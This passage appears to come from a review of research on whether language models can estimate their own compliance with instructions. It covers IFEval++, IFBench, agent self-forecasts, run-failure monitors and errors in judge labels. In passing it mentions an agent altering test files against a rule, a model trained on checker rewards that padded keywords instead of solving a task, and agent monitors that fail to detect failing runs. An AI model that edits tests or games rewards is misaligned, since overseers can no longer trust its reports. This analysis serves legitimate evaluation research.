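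The team then built a benchmark from what they call cousin prompts, which make nearly the same request with small differences. A language model wrote three kinds. If the original prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, the first kind rephrases the request but keeps the constraint. The second adds a compatible constraint as a distractor, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the checker does not test. The third changes the constraint, for example to "around 450 words", and the checker's settings change to match. When a constraint can't be adjusted, such as a requirement to reply in JSON, the task changes instead.

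Prompts written by a model can contain contradictions or fail to match the checker. To filter out these flawed prompts, the researchers gave another model each new prompt and the checker's code. That model caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

The benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 test cases. Each contains an original IFEval prompt and nine cousins, three of each kind. The metric, reliable@k, gives credit for a case only if the model passes all $k$ prompts. With $I_j$ equal to 1 if the response to prompt $j$ meets all its constraints and 0 otherwise,

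$$\text{reliable@}k=\prod_{j=1}^{k} I_j$$

The score for a model is the average over the 541 cases, and reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reports results for 46 models, using greedy decoding. Here are four of them, in per cent:

| Model | Original only | With three rephrasings | With three distractors | With three changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
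|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The largest drop, 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, is relative to its original accuracy, and equals 35.8 percentage points in absolute terms. The drop doesn't measure how much more often the model fails on cousin prompts, because reliable@10 requires ten passes and accuracy requires one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in 66% of cases. It passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures must cluster in particular cases.

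A model that always failed the same cases, however they were worded, would have no drop. The drop therefore depends on how widely failures are spread across cases and on whether the cousins are harder than the originals. Accuracy does not measure this spread, so a model can rank differently on the two measures. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on accuracy but seventh on reliable@10.

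The size of the drop also depended on the type of constraint. For six leading models, the average fell from 79.7% to 38.7% for replies entirely in capital letters, but only from 99.1% to 96.0% for including a title. Some system messages that gave the model a persona reduced reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and a system message encouraging the model to follow instructions did not improve it.

### Stable responses to one wording

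The uncertainty methods that compare repeated samples keep the prompt fixed. They can show whether random sampling changes the outcome, but not whether a different wording would. The researchers compared the two by sampling ten responses to each original prompt at a temperature of 1 and counting the prompts for which all ten passed. The last column of the table follows from their figures. It gives the smallest possible share of these stable cases in which at least one prompt in the set of ten fails:

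| Model | Accuracy | Ten samples of one prompt pass | All ten cousins pass | Stable cases with a failing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% | at least 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% | at least 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% | at least 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% | at least 17% |

In all of these stable cases, an entropy score based on whether the ten samples comply would be 0. Yet Qwen2.5-7B fails a closely related request in at least a third of its stable cases.

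Two of the three kinds of cousin prompt change what the user asks for, so not all of these failures come from wording. Rephrasing alone lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by only about three points, even though the model had to pass four prompts instead of one, but it lowered Qwen3-0.6B's by nearly 17. Consistent results on one wording are therefore better evidence of how a model will handle a paraphrase when the model is strong, but they are weak evidence of how it will handle a similar request with a different number in it.

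The two sources of variation add up in a simple way. Let $q_w$ be the chance that a response complies with wording $w$, and let $\bar q$ be the average over wordings. If the wording is random too, the variance of the outcome is

$$\bar q(1-\bar q)=\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[q_w(1-q_w)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_w(q_w)$$

The first term on the right is the variation among samples of the same prompt, and the second is the variation between prompts. Suppose a model always complies with three of four wordings and never with the fourth. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and all of it lies between wordings, so sampling any one wording a hundred times would show no variation.

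### Disagreement between wordings as a score

To estimate this second term, a program can change the instruction and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. The idea goes back to Kung, Yin and colleagues, who introduced it in *Active Instruction Tuning* (2023) as a way to choose training tasks. They deleted random words from a task's instruction and measured the change in the probability of the model's original output. With $y$ as that output, $x$ as the input, $I_0$ as the original instruction and $I_1,\dots,I_k$ as the altered ones, their "prompt uncertainty" for one input is

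$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|P(y|I_0,x)-P(y|I_j,x)\bigr|$$

If the output has a probability of 0.60 under the original instruction and 0.55, 0.20 and 0.65 under three altered ones, the changes are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05, and the prompt uncertainty is their average, 0.17. Kung and colleagues averaged prompt uncertainty over each task's inputs and trained on the tasks with the highest averages.

The measure could mislead if someone used it to predict compliance, which it was not designed to do. Suppose a user asks for no commas and the model uses them anyway. Deleting words from the instruction barely changes the output, so prompt uncertainty is low even though the response is wrong. If the model follows the instruction, deleting the word "no" may change the output a lot, so the compliant response looks more uncertain. Replacing deletions with paraphrases that keep the meaning would fix the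 second case but not the first.

A better score for compliance would be the share of wordings for which the response passes. It requires a response to each wording and a checker or judge for each response. For constraints that a program can check, it has the same drawback as repeated sampling, because the user could simply test the response. It may still help a developer choose a reliable wording for a prompt that thousands of people will use.

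*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* tests whether compliance can be predicted from the prompt before the model writes anything. For each of two models, the test used 600 prompts that the model had followed and 600 that it had not. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9, had an AUROC of 0.549 for Qwen3-8B and 0.518 for Qwen2.5-7B. Prompt perplexity did about as poorly, at 0.497 and 0.529. Linear probes at the last prompt token, trained on another 400 prompts, reached 0.757 and 0.759.

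This test measured compliance directly, and its results for stated confidence agree with Heo and colleagues' on newer models. The probe results are harder to interpret. The team chose the best layer using the same 1,200 prompts on which it reports results. It also gives no constraint-type baseline, so the probes may have detected little more than the type of constraint, as in Heo and colleagues' companion study. The training and test prompts did not overlap, but related prompts from one test case could presumably appear in both sets.

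### Constraints outside the training data

Users also give constraints that the models' training did not cover. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test this, with 58 constraints that are not among IFEval's 25, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They added the constraints to 300 unreleased user prompts, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt. Leading models in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval.

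Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. One of their training experiments separates the two better. They trained a model on some constraints with one range of numbers and tested it on another, for example training with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing with limits of 1 to 20. The model did consistently worse than when the training range included the test range, although the constraints were otherwise the same.

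A model's confidence could stay high while its compliance falls if that confidence depends on how familiar a constraint's general form is. For example, a model that reports 0.85 confidence on new constraints but meets only 45% of them would be overconfident by 40 percentage points. IFBench measures only compliance, so its results don't show whether this happens, but Heo and colleagues' probes lost nearly all their ranking ability on unseen types of instruction.

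More training on constraints can make a model's general responses worse. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with checkers supplying the reward. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model rates general responses. In an extreme case, a model received a word problem about the price of flowers, along with constraints on keywords, length and highlighting. It repeated the required keywords in bold and did not solve the problem. An uncertainty estimate trained only on checker labels would not learn to treat such a response as a failure.

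### Ambiguous and contradictory requests

Sometimes the uncertainty belongs to the request. If a user asks for a reply in "two lines", one response may have two short sentences in a single paragraph and another may put each sentence on its own line. Whether a response complies depends on what the user meant. With $r$ as a possible reading of the request,

$$P(\text{comply})=\sum_{r}P(r)\,P(\text{comply}\mid r)$$

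where $P(r)$ is the chance that the user meant reading $r$. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user meant two separate lines, and the model writes for that reading and succeeds 95% of the time. If such a response never satisfies the other reading, its chance of complying is 0.57. Better formatting skills could raise this to 0.60 at most, while a short question to the user could raise it to 0.95.

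Ambiguity can also affect a benchmark whose labels appear exact. In the pilot test with word counts, models had the most trouble with "around". A checker has to turn "around 450 words" into a fixed range that the prompt doesn't state, so some failures may come from models reading "around" differently from the checker rather than from poor counting.

The same researchers found and corrected several faults in IFEval. One prompt required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to use no commas. High uncertainty would be right for any response to that prompt, but another draft could not help. Another prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker was set to require fewer than six. A model that followed the written instruction would fail the check, and a good uncertainty estimate would look wrong. Such errors are few, but they remain in tests that use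 the original labels.

Nan and colleagues tried to identify the source of uncertainty from several responses to the same question. A second model examines how the responses disagree and infers whether the question is ambiguous, the first model lacks some knowledge, or both. With the request for two lines, disagreement about what counts as a line would suggest ambiguity. Responses clearly written as separate lines, but with three or four of them, would suggest that the first model has difficulty with the constraint.

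This would help an operator choose between asking the user and trying again, which a single confidence value of 0.57 cannot do. But Nan and colleagues worked with questions, so the method remains untested on constraints of this kind. It also detects ambiguity only when the responses disagree. If a model always takes "two lines" to mean two sentences, its samples will agree and the method will miss the ambiguity.

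### Confidence over many steps

When an agent carries out an instruction in several steps, an early mistake can affect every later step. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, surveyed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. They sorted the methods by the source of the uncertainty, how it is estimated, and the stage of the agent's work, such as planning, using a tool or retrieving a document. Work on agents was nearly absent from their collection before 2024 and grew rapidly through 2025 and 2026. Most of the methods this work builds on were designed for answering one question at a time.

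Lin and colleagues emphasise that calibration at each step does not imply calibration for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, has a 99% chance of success at each, and reports 0.99 every time, so that it is perfectly calibrated at each step. The chance that all 50 steps succeed is 0.61 if they are independent, but by the same limits that apply to several constraints, it can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.99. When errors occur together, multiplying the step confidences underestimates the chance of a run with no errors. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were related in real agent runs, so treating them as independent is unsafe.

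They also proposed measuring expected calibration error at several checkpoints during a run instead of once at the end. Suppose an agent reports 0.8 confidence throughout, and is right 90% of the time at an early checkpoint and 70% at a late one. If both checkpoints have the same number of cases, pooling the cases makes the agent look perfectly calibrated, although it is underconfident early and overconfident late. Pooling similarly hid overconfidence at later stages in their experiments, which used four models and up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

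Lin and colleagues predict whether the whole run will succeed, so their target measures completion rather than compliance. The two can differ for agents, as they do for text. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to fix a fault without changing the test files, and the agent could fix the fault but change a test file. A forecast of 0.9 that the run will succeed doesn't show how likely the agent is to follow the rule.

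### Forecasts before a terminal task

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their own success at terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure a system, repair code or process data. Before taking any action, each model read the task description and gave a probability between 0 and 1 that it would complete the task. The team averaged five estimates per task and compared them with the results of up to 32 attempts, graded by each task's own tests.

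They compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2. All three were overconfident on both benchmarks. On the 100 tasks of OpenThoughts-TBLite, the average forecast exceeded the success rate by 13 to 38 percentage points. On the 89 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15 points for GLM-5.2, 24 for Tmax-9B and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column of this table, which covers TBLite, gives the Brier score that a model would get by forecasting its overall success rate for every task:

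| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Every model did worse than the constant forecast, which does not distinguish between tasks. Overconfidence explains much of this. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its forecasts would reduce the Brier scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, close to those of the constant forecasts. The forecasts could still rank tasks usefully if their spread is wrong as well as their average, but the study does not report AUROC, which would measure how well they rank tasks.

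A forecast can reveal little about how a model will perform. On a Terminal-Bench 2.1 task about authentication for a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Suvarna and colleagues also had each model score finished attempts from their logs, using 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task. The highest-scoring attempt succeeded 64.6% of the time for GLM-5.2, 55.4% for Tmax-9B and 54.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 42.0% for a random choice and 85.0% for a perfect choice. Reading the logs therefore helped all three models choose, but the two small ones missed most of the possible gain.

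All of these figures measure completion. Compliance appears only in a separate analysis, in which GPT-5 labelled failed attempts by type of failure. For every model, one of the most frequent labels was for contradicting an explicit requirement or prohibition in the task. The analysis leaves out attempts that passed the tests but broke a rule. The forecasts also don't give a separate probability for disobedience.

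### Difficult tasks and failing runs

A forecast based only on the task description cannot show which of several attempts at the same task will fail. Other methods monitor the agent as it works, and their published AUROCs are often between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this performance comes from recognising difficult tasks.

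They give an example with two programming tasks, each of which an agent attempts ten times. It solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempts and gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, all runs get the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. Ordinary AUROC is a mixture of the two kinds of comparison:

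$$A_{\text{pool}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of success–failure pairs whose runs come from the same model and task. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do. In the large collections the team studied, fewer than one pair in a thousand did, so pooled AUROC contained almost no information about whether a monitor could tell a failing run from a successful one.

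One collection has 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models on software tasks. The team trained predictors on features such as message length, errors and repeated actions in the first few turns:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
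| Failure rate of the task, without the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The failure rate has by far the best pooled score but cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task. The run itself becomes more informative as it goes on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement is not only due to short runs dropping out of the data.

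Stronger agents were harder to monitor. Across 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two to twenty turns, although pooled AUROC was about 0.66. In another collection with 17 models, the weakest model had a within-task AUROC of 0.83, while the two strongest had 0.44 and 0.49. These models also differ in ways other than ability, so ability may not be the cause.

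Linear probes on the internal states of two open models did not help much either. They averaged about 0.51 within a task in the first ten turns, although they could identify the software project almost perfectly.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to test how much a monitor would help. With a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that chose tasks by estimated success rate solved 162 of them, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in turn. The policy also used each task's average token use, calculated from the full data, so a new system would probably gain less. On runs by another model, using a monitor to stop attempts after five turns gave no improvement over task selection alone. The monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, to be useful there, but existing early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

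This work also measures completion, but its method would suit a test of compliance. For the rule against changing test files, a researcher could run an agent many times on each task, label each run by whether the agent kept the rule, and compare only runs of the same task. The labels would have to come from the log, since an agent might change a file and later restore it. The test would need many runs if violations were rare. If an agent breaks the rule in 2% of runs, ten runs of a task have only an 18% chance of including a violation, so most tasks would have no violating run to compare with a compliant one.

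## Why research concentrated on factual questions

In 2024, Heo and colleagues wrote that uncertainty about following instructions had received little attention, because most research dealt with tasks such as question answering and summarisation. This is still largely true, although a few studies have since tested compliance. The reasons are harder to establish, because researchers seldom explain in their papers why they left a task out.

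### Tasks in major evaluations

Since 2023, most evaluations of uncertainty methods have used questions with known answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) ran its own experiments on question sets, as did several evaluations from 2026. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) uses long answers to scientific questions, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) has models verify their own answers. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compares 33 models across academic subjects, and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) tests confidence on four question sets. Some evaluations include other tasks, such as code generation in *Look Before You Leap* (2023), an early study of 17 models, and agents in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026).

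The table is a selection of large and recent studies, so its proportions may not match those of the whole field:

| Study | Year | Tasks | Scores compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 2023 | Trivia questions, questions about a passage | No |
| *Look Before You Leap* | 2023 | Language tasks, code generation | No |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 2024 | Mostly factual questions, also biographies | No |
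| Heo and colleagues | 2024 | IFEval and two sets of responses to similar prompts | Yes |
| *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* | 2025 | Question sets, including TruthfulQA and SciQ | No |
| Tao and colleagues | 2025 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | No |
| *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* | 2025 | IFEval prompts and variants | Yes, in one experiment |
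| *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* | 2026 | Scientific questions | No |
| *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* | 2026 | Multiple choice (ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA) | No |
| *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* | 2026 | Multiple choice (MMLU) | No |
| *The Origins of Stochasticity* | 2026 | Trivia, school mathematics, programming | No |
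| Wang and Zhang | 2026 | Open and multiple-choice questions | No |
| Arana and colleagues | 2026 | School mathematics, multiple choice, instructions | Yes, in 30 of 130 prompts |
| *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* | 2026 | Question sets, including SciQ and SimpleQA | No |
| *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* | 2026 | Agent tasks | No, scores task success |

*The Origins of Stochasticity*, from June 2026, is among the broadest of these studies. It tests 21 methods with seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage, and it also classifies dozens of methods by the source of the uncertainty they measure. The classification starts from a simple description of how a model produces an output $y$ from a prompt $x$:

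$$y=f_{\text{decoding}}\bigl(P_{\mathcal V}(x,\theta)\bigr)$$

Uncertainty can come from the prompt, the model's parameters ($\theta$), the probabilities it gives to tokens ($P_{\mathcal V}$), or the rule that turns those probabilities into text ($f_{\text{decoding}}$). All four are reasons an output might have been different, and none depends on what the output is supposed to achieve. If a model uses commas every time a user bans them, its compliance may show no variation from any of these sources.

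Deg and EigV, the two methods with the best overall results, compare the meanings of repeated samples by treating them as a network in which similar responses have stronger links. This works well when correct answers resemble each other, but responses that comply with the same instruction can have very different meanings. Of the three tasks, the programming problems are the closest to a compliance test, because running the code determines whether it succeeds. But these tests measure whether the code does its job, not whether it follows a separate rule, such as a ban on outside libraries.

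### Work from the past year

A search of arXiv preprints posted since December 2025, run on 4 December 2026 with the query "uncertainty estimation for instruction following constraint compliance prediction", returned eight papers. Four deal with compliance but don't estimate a model's confidence in it. For example, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measures how often models follow each type of constraint, and whether this depends on the constraint's position in a list. The other four deal with navigation or robots.

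A single search with one wording is weak evidence that nothing else exists. The search missed Arana and colleagues' study and *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, both of which compare confidence scores with compliance. Some probe studies, such as Agarwal's work on banned ingredients, are also close to direct tests. As of 4 December 2026, the evidence suggests that direct tests are rare, but not that there are none.

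### Motives, data and timing

Many papers on uncertainty cite false statements by models as their motivation. Wang and Zhang begin with fluent but incorrect answers and the damage these could do in medicine, law and finance. Tao and colleagues mention a New York lawyer who submitted case citations that ChatGPT had made up. These examples explain the interest in facts but not why researchers left out instructions. Heo and colleagues address the omission, and say that factual correctness was the primary concern.

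Research may have concentrated on factual questions because factual errors are harder for readers to notice than failures to follow instructions. Readers often can't spot a false citation without looking it up, but they can see at once that a summary runs to three pages when they asked for one. Some failures to follow instructions are also hard to notice, however. A client of a counselling service, for example, might not know that the operator had told the model to avoid a subject.

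Question sets are also convenient because they come with short reference answers. In *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026), a program labels answers to three question sets by comparing the model's first answer with the reference. It uses ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the reference is "John Gamgee" and the model writes "It was John Gamgee", two of the model's four words match, and so do both words of the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of 1/2 and 1, or 0.67. "It was not John Gamgee" still scores 0.57, so the labels can be wrong, but producing them takes almost no work. A request to write about exercise without commas has no such reference, because countless different texts would comply, so someone has to write a checker for each type of constraint.

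New studies have a reason to reuse existing tests, because doing so makes it easier to compare new methods with older ones. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, for example, follows Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 evaluation. The habit may go back further, to image and text classifiers, where every input has one correct label. A trivia question also has one right answer, so researchers could carry over the same measures with few changes. Gillis and Trappenberg centre their 2026 survey on classification and call uncertainty in language models an "emerging adjacent area". Both explanations are inferences from how the studies are designed, since none of the studies gives either as a reason for leaving out compliance.

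Timing explains the focus on factual questions only in the early years. When Zhou and colleagues released IFEval in November 2023, researchers had already introduced P(True), self-consistency, semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and several ways of asking a model for its confidence. Heo and colleagues posted the first version of their study eleven months later. All the evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in the table could have used IFEval.

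Dhamani and Maher noticed a related gap early, though theirs concerned completing tasks rather than complying with instructions. In *The Tyranny of Possibilities in the Design of Task-Oriented LLM Systems* (2023), they wanted systems to predict whether they could complete a task, so that they could refuse it, ask for help or change their approach. They found that existing research covered only "simpler tasks" and offered no clear path to complex ones. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), from the same month as the first version of Heo and colleagues' paper, names three applications in its abstract: detecting unfamiliar inputs, labelling data and clarifying questions.

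The methods may also have discouraged tests on constraints. Heo and colleagues describe semantic entropy as the gold standard for factual tasks but doubt that it suits instructions. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) ties such methods even more closely to facts. It modifies six ways of comparing sampled answers and reports an average AUROC gain of 0.04 to 0.12 when the label comes from the greedy answer. For semantic entropy, AUROC rises from 0.610 to 0.726. Grouping answers by the fact they state still ignores their form, which many constraints concern. That is a good reason not to apply semantic entropy to constraints without changing it. Stated confidence and probes don't have this problem because they need no grouping.

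Evaluators have also discarded some failures to follow instructions, as Tao and colleagues did with badly formatted replies. *Transfer-Prompting* (2025) came closer to testing compliance, because it reports both how often models follow instructions and how confident they are. But it compares confidence with the accuracy of valid responses, not with compliance. Using the same responses to test compliance might not have been simple, since a response in the wrong format often contains no readable confidence score.

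Reference answers and established test methods seem the most convincing of these explanations for the period after 2023. Concern about false statements had always existed, and IFEval had made automatic labels available for at least some constraints.

### The objection from checkers

A program can check whether a finished response meets a constraint such as a word limit, so no uncertainty estimate is needed in that case. The belief that this is true of compliance in general may have influenced the choice to test facts, although none of the studies above gives it as a reason.

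Uncertainty estimates are useful for trivia questions even though a program can compare each answer with a reference, because researchers use the references only to test a method and then apply it to questions without a known answer. Users can check a word limit on any new response by counting the words, so tests on word limits matter mainly as a stand-in for constraints that a program can't check.

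Checking constraints on tone or style requires a judge, and a judge's verdict is uncertain. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to score each constraint from 0 to 1, and gives the whole response the lowest score. If three constraints score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the response scores 0.4, although the average is 0.73. This makes sense if one violation counts as failure. But the scores measure how well a response satisfies each constraint, not the probability that it does. If they were probabilities, the chance of meeting all three constraints would be at most 0.4, and usually lower.

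A checker also can't help before there is a response to check. Suppose a system can use a small model at cost $s$ or a large one at cost $L$, the large one always complies, and checking is free. If the small model complies with probability $p$, trying it first costs $s+(1-p)L$ on average, while going straight to the large model costs $L$. A prediction made in advance saves money only when

$$p<\frac{s}{L}$$

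If the small model costs a fifth as much as the larger one, the system should skip it only when its chance of following the instructions is below 20%. Forecasting compliance therefore adds little when text is cheap to generate and a good checker is available. Forecasts are more useful when a failed attempt does harm or takes hours, or when the user receives a response while the model is still producing it.

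Many instructions can't be checked automatically until someone writes a program to do it. For example, a user might ask for a biography that includes nothing that could identify a former employer. To check this, a program would need a list of names, products, places and events, and making the list would take longer than reading one biography. A language model could write the program, but the user would still have to know whether it matches the request. A mistake in the program affects every response it checks, as with IFEval's faulty letter count.

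Labels are therefore harder to obtain for the constraints where uncertainty estimates would be more useful. This probably weakened the incentive to study uncertainty in instruction following, though it doesn't make such research pointless.

### Errors in the labels

When a judge model supplies the labels, its mistakes affect the measured quality of an uncertainty method. Suppose these mistakes are unrelated to the method's confidence. Let $a$ be the share of passed responses that really comply, $b$ the share of failed responses that really break the constraint, and $A$ the true AUROC. The expected result is

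$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(a+b-1)(A-0.5)$$

The table applies this to a judge that is right about 90% of compliant responses and 90% of violations, and a method with a true AUROC of 0.80:

| True compliance rate | $a$ | $b$ | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 85% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but when 95% of responses comply, about two-thirds of the responses it marks as failures are compliant. Its failure verdicts therefore become less reliable as the model under test improves.

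Factual research has this problem too. Ilia and Aziz (2026) examined 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation for *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, all from the ACL Anthology, a collection of computational linguistics papers. Sixty-one (91%) used automatic labels of correctness, and only 14 of those (23%) compared the labels with human judgements. The labels most often came from a judge model (26 papers), followed by measures of word overlap (19). The survey's categories don't show how many papers tested instruction following, and the Anthology leaves out conferences such as ICLR, where Heo and colleagues published.

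Ilia and Aziz then had people label four models' answers to 300 factual questions. They ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with automatic ones. They conclude that label errors tend to harm informative methods most. When the labels were poor, the best method often fell to between fourth and sixth place, though part of this drop is unavoidable because a method in first place cannot rise.

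Their results also suggest that poor labels favour sequence probability. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the best method by human labels was stated confidence, P(True) or agreement with other samples. With the poor labels, that method's average rank was between 4.4 and 6.4. In the other three combinations, the best method was a form of sequence probability, and its average rank stayed between 1.2 and 2.1. This fits Santilli and colleagues' finding that length can bias both confidence scores and measures of correctness. Label errors that are related to the confidence scores in this way can change which method ranks first, whereas unrelated errors only make the differences between methods smaller on average.

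A compliance test scored by a judge would face both kinds of error. *MCJudgeBench* gives some reason for concern, because its judges often passed responses that met a constraint only in part. Constraints that a program can check largely avoid the problem, which is why Heo and colleagues chose IFEval.

### Too few failures

AUROC compares a model's successes with its failures, so it is hard to estimate precisely when a strong model makes few mistakes on an easy test. This is why GPT-4o's AUROC in Arana and colleagues' study has a wide confidence interval, from 0.514, which is close to guessing, to 0.768, which would be useful in practice.

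When a model succeeds on many prompts and fails on only $e$, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{12e}$. GPT-5 has an accuracy of 95.9% on IFEval, so it fails about 22 of the 541 prompts. With that few failures, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. Narrowing that range to between 0.45 and 0.55 would take about 130 failures, or about 3,200 prompts at the same failure rate.

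Factual tests have run into the same difficulty. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Claude Opus 4.6 made eight errors on 250 humanities questions, and its AUROC of 0.704 had an interval from 0.421 to 0.940. On applied subjects it made 18 errors, and the interval was much narrower, from 0.765 to 0.923. A result based on few cases can still be useful. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, one model succeeded at only ten tasks on a benchmark, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.833, with an interval from 0.749 to 0.906.

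When models fail too rarely, researchers usually turn to harder questions, and they could use harder constraints too. Each of the leading models in 2025 would have failed at least 150 times on IFBench. A shortage of failures also can't explain why there were so few tests in 2023 and 2024, since the models that Heo and colleagues used broke an instruction in 36% to 46% of their responses.

### Related work under other names

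Some research uses similar words for a different quantity. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation*, built an uncertainty-aware reward model. A reward model scores responses so that a language model can learn to produce better ones. Theirs learned from 432,750 comparisons in which one of two responses was preferred. If the preferred response gets reward $R_c$ and the rejected one gets $R_r$, the probability that the preference is in that direction is

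$$P(\text{chosen better})=\sigma(R_c-R_r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that a logistic probe uses to turn a sum into a probability. To measure uncertainty, the system scores each pair many times and randomly switches off parts of the network each time. Suppose the difference in reward is 1 in every pass. The probability is always 0.73, and the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero. If the difference is −1 in half of the passes and 3 in the rest, the average is still 1, but the probability alternates between 0.27 and 0.95. The epistemic part is then 0.41 bits. The team combined the epistemic and aleatoric parts into one score, and used it to select training data and to adjust how much a model learns from each example.

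This number measures uncertainty about which response people would prefer, not the chance that a response meets its constraints. "Instruction following" here means general helpfulness, and the reported gains are on Vicuna and MT-bench, which measure conversation quality. Preference and meeting constraints can conflict. In the team's analysis of 10,000 training examples, longer responses tended to get higher rewards and lower uncertainty. If the model behaved the same way under a word limit, it could assign a high reward and low uncertainty to a response that exceeded the limit.

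Measures of reliability relate more closely to compliance, but they describe a model's overall record rather than individual responses. The reliable@k score measures how often a model succeeds on every prompt in a group of similar ones. The rates for each constraint in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* could serve as a simple forecast. If a model follows a type of constraint 70% of the time, 0.7 is a reasonable confidence before anything else is known. But every response with that constraint would get the same score, so the forecast could not identify which ones violate it.

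*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) scores compliance and accuracy separately, as any test of confidence in compliance would also need to do. It attributes many violations of word limits to training that rewards helpful, comprehensive answers. It predicted that removing the pressure to give such answers would improve compliance by 40% to 50%. The average improvement was 598%, far outside that range, yet the paper counts the prediction as confirmed. Still, if such training is a major cause, a model may break a word limit even when it lacks no knowledge, and a method that detects gaps in factual knowledge would then have nothing to find.

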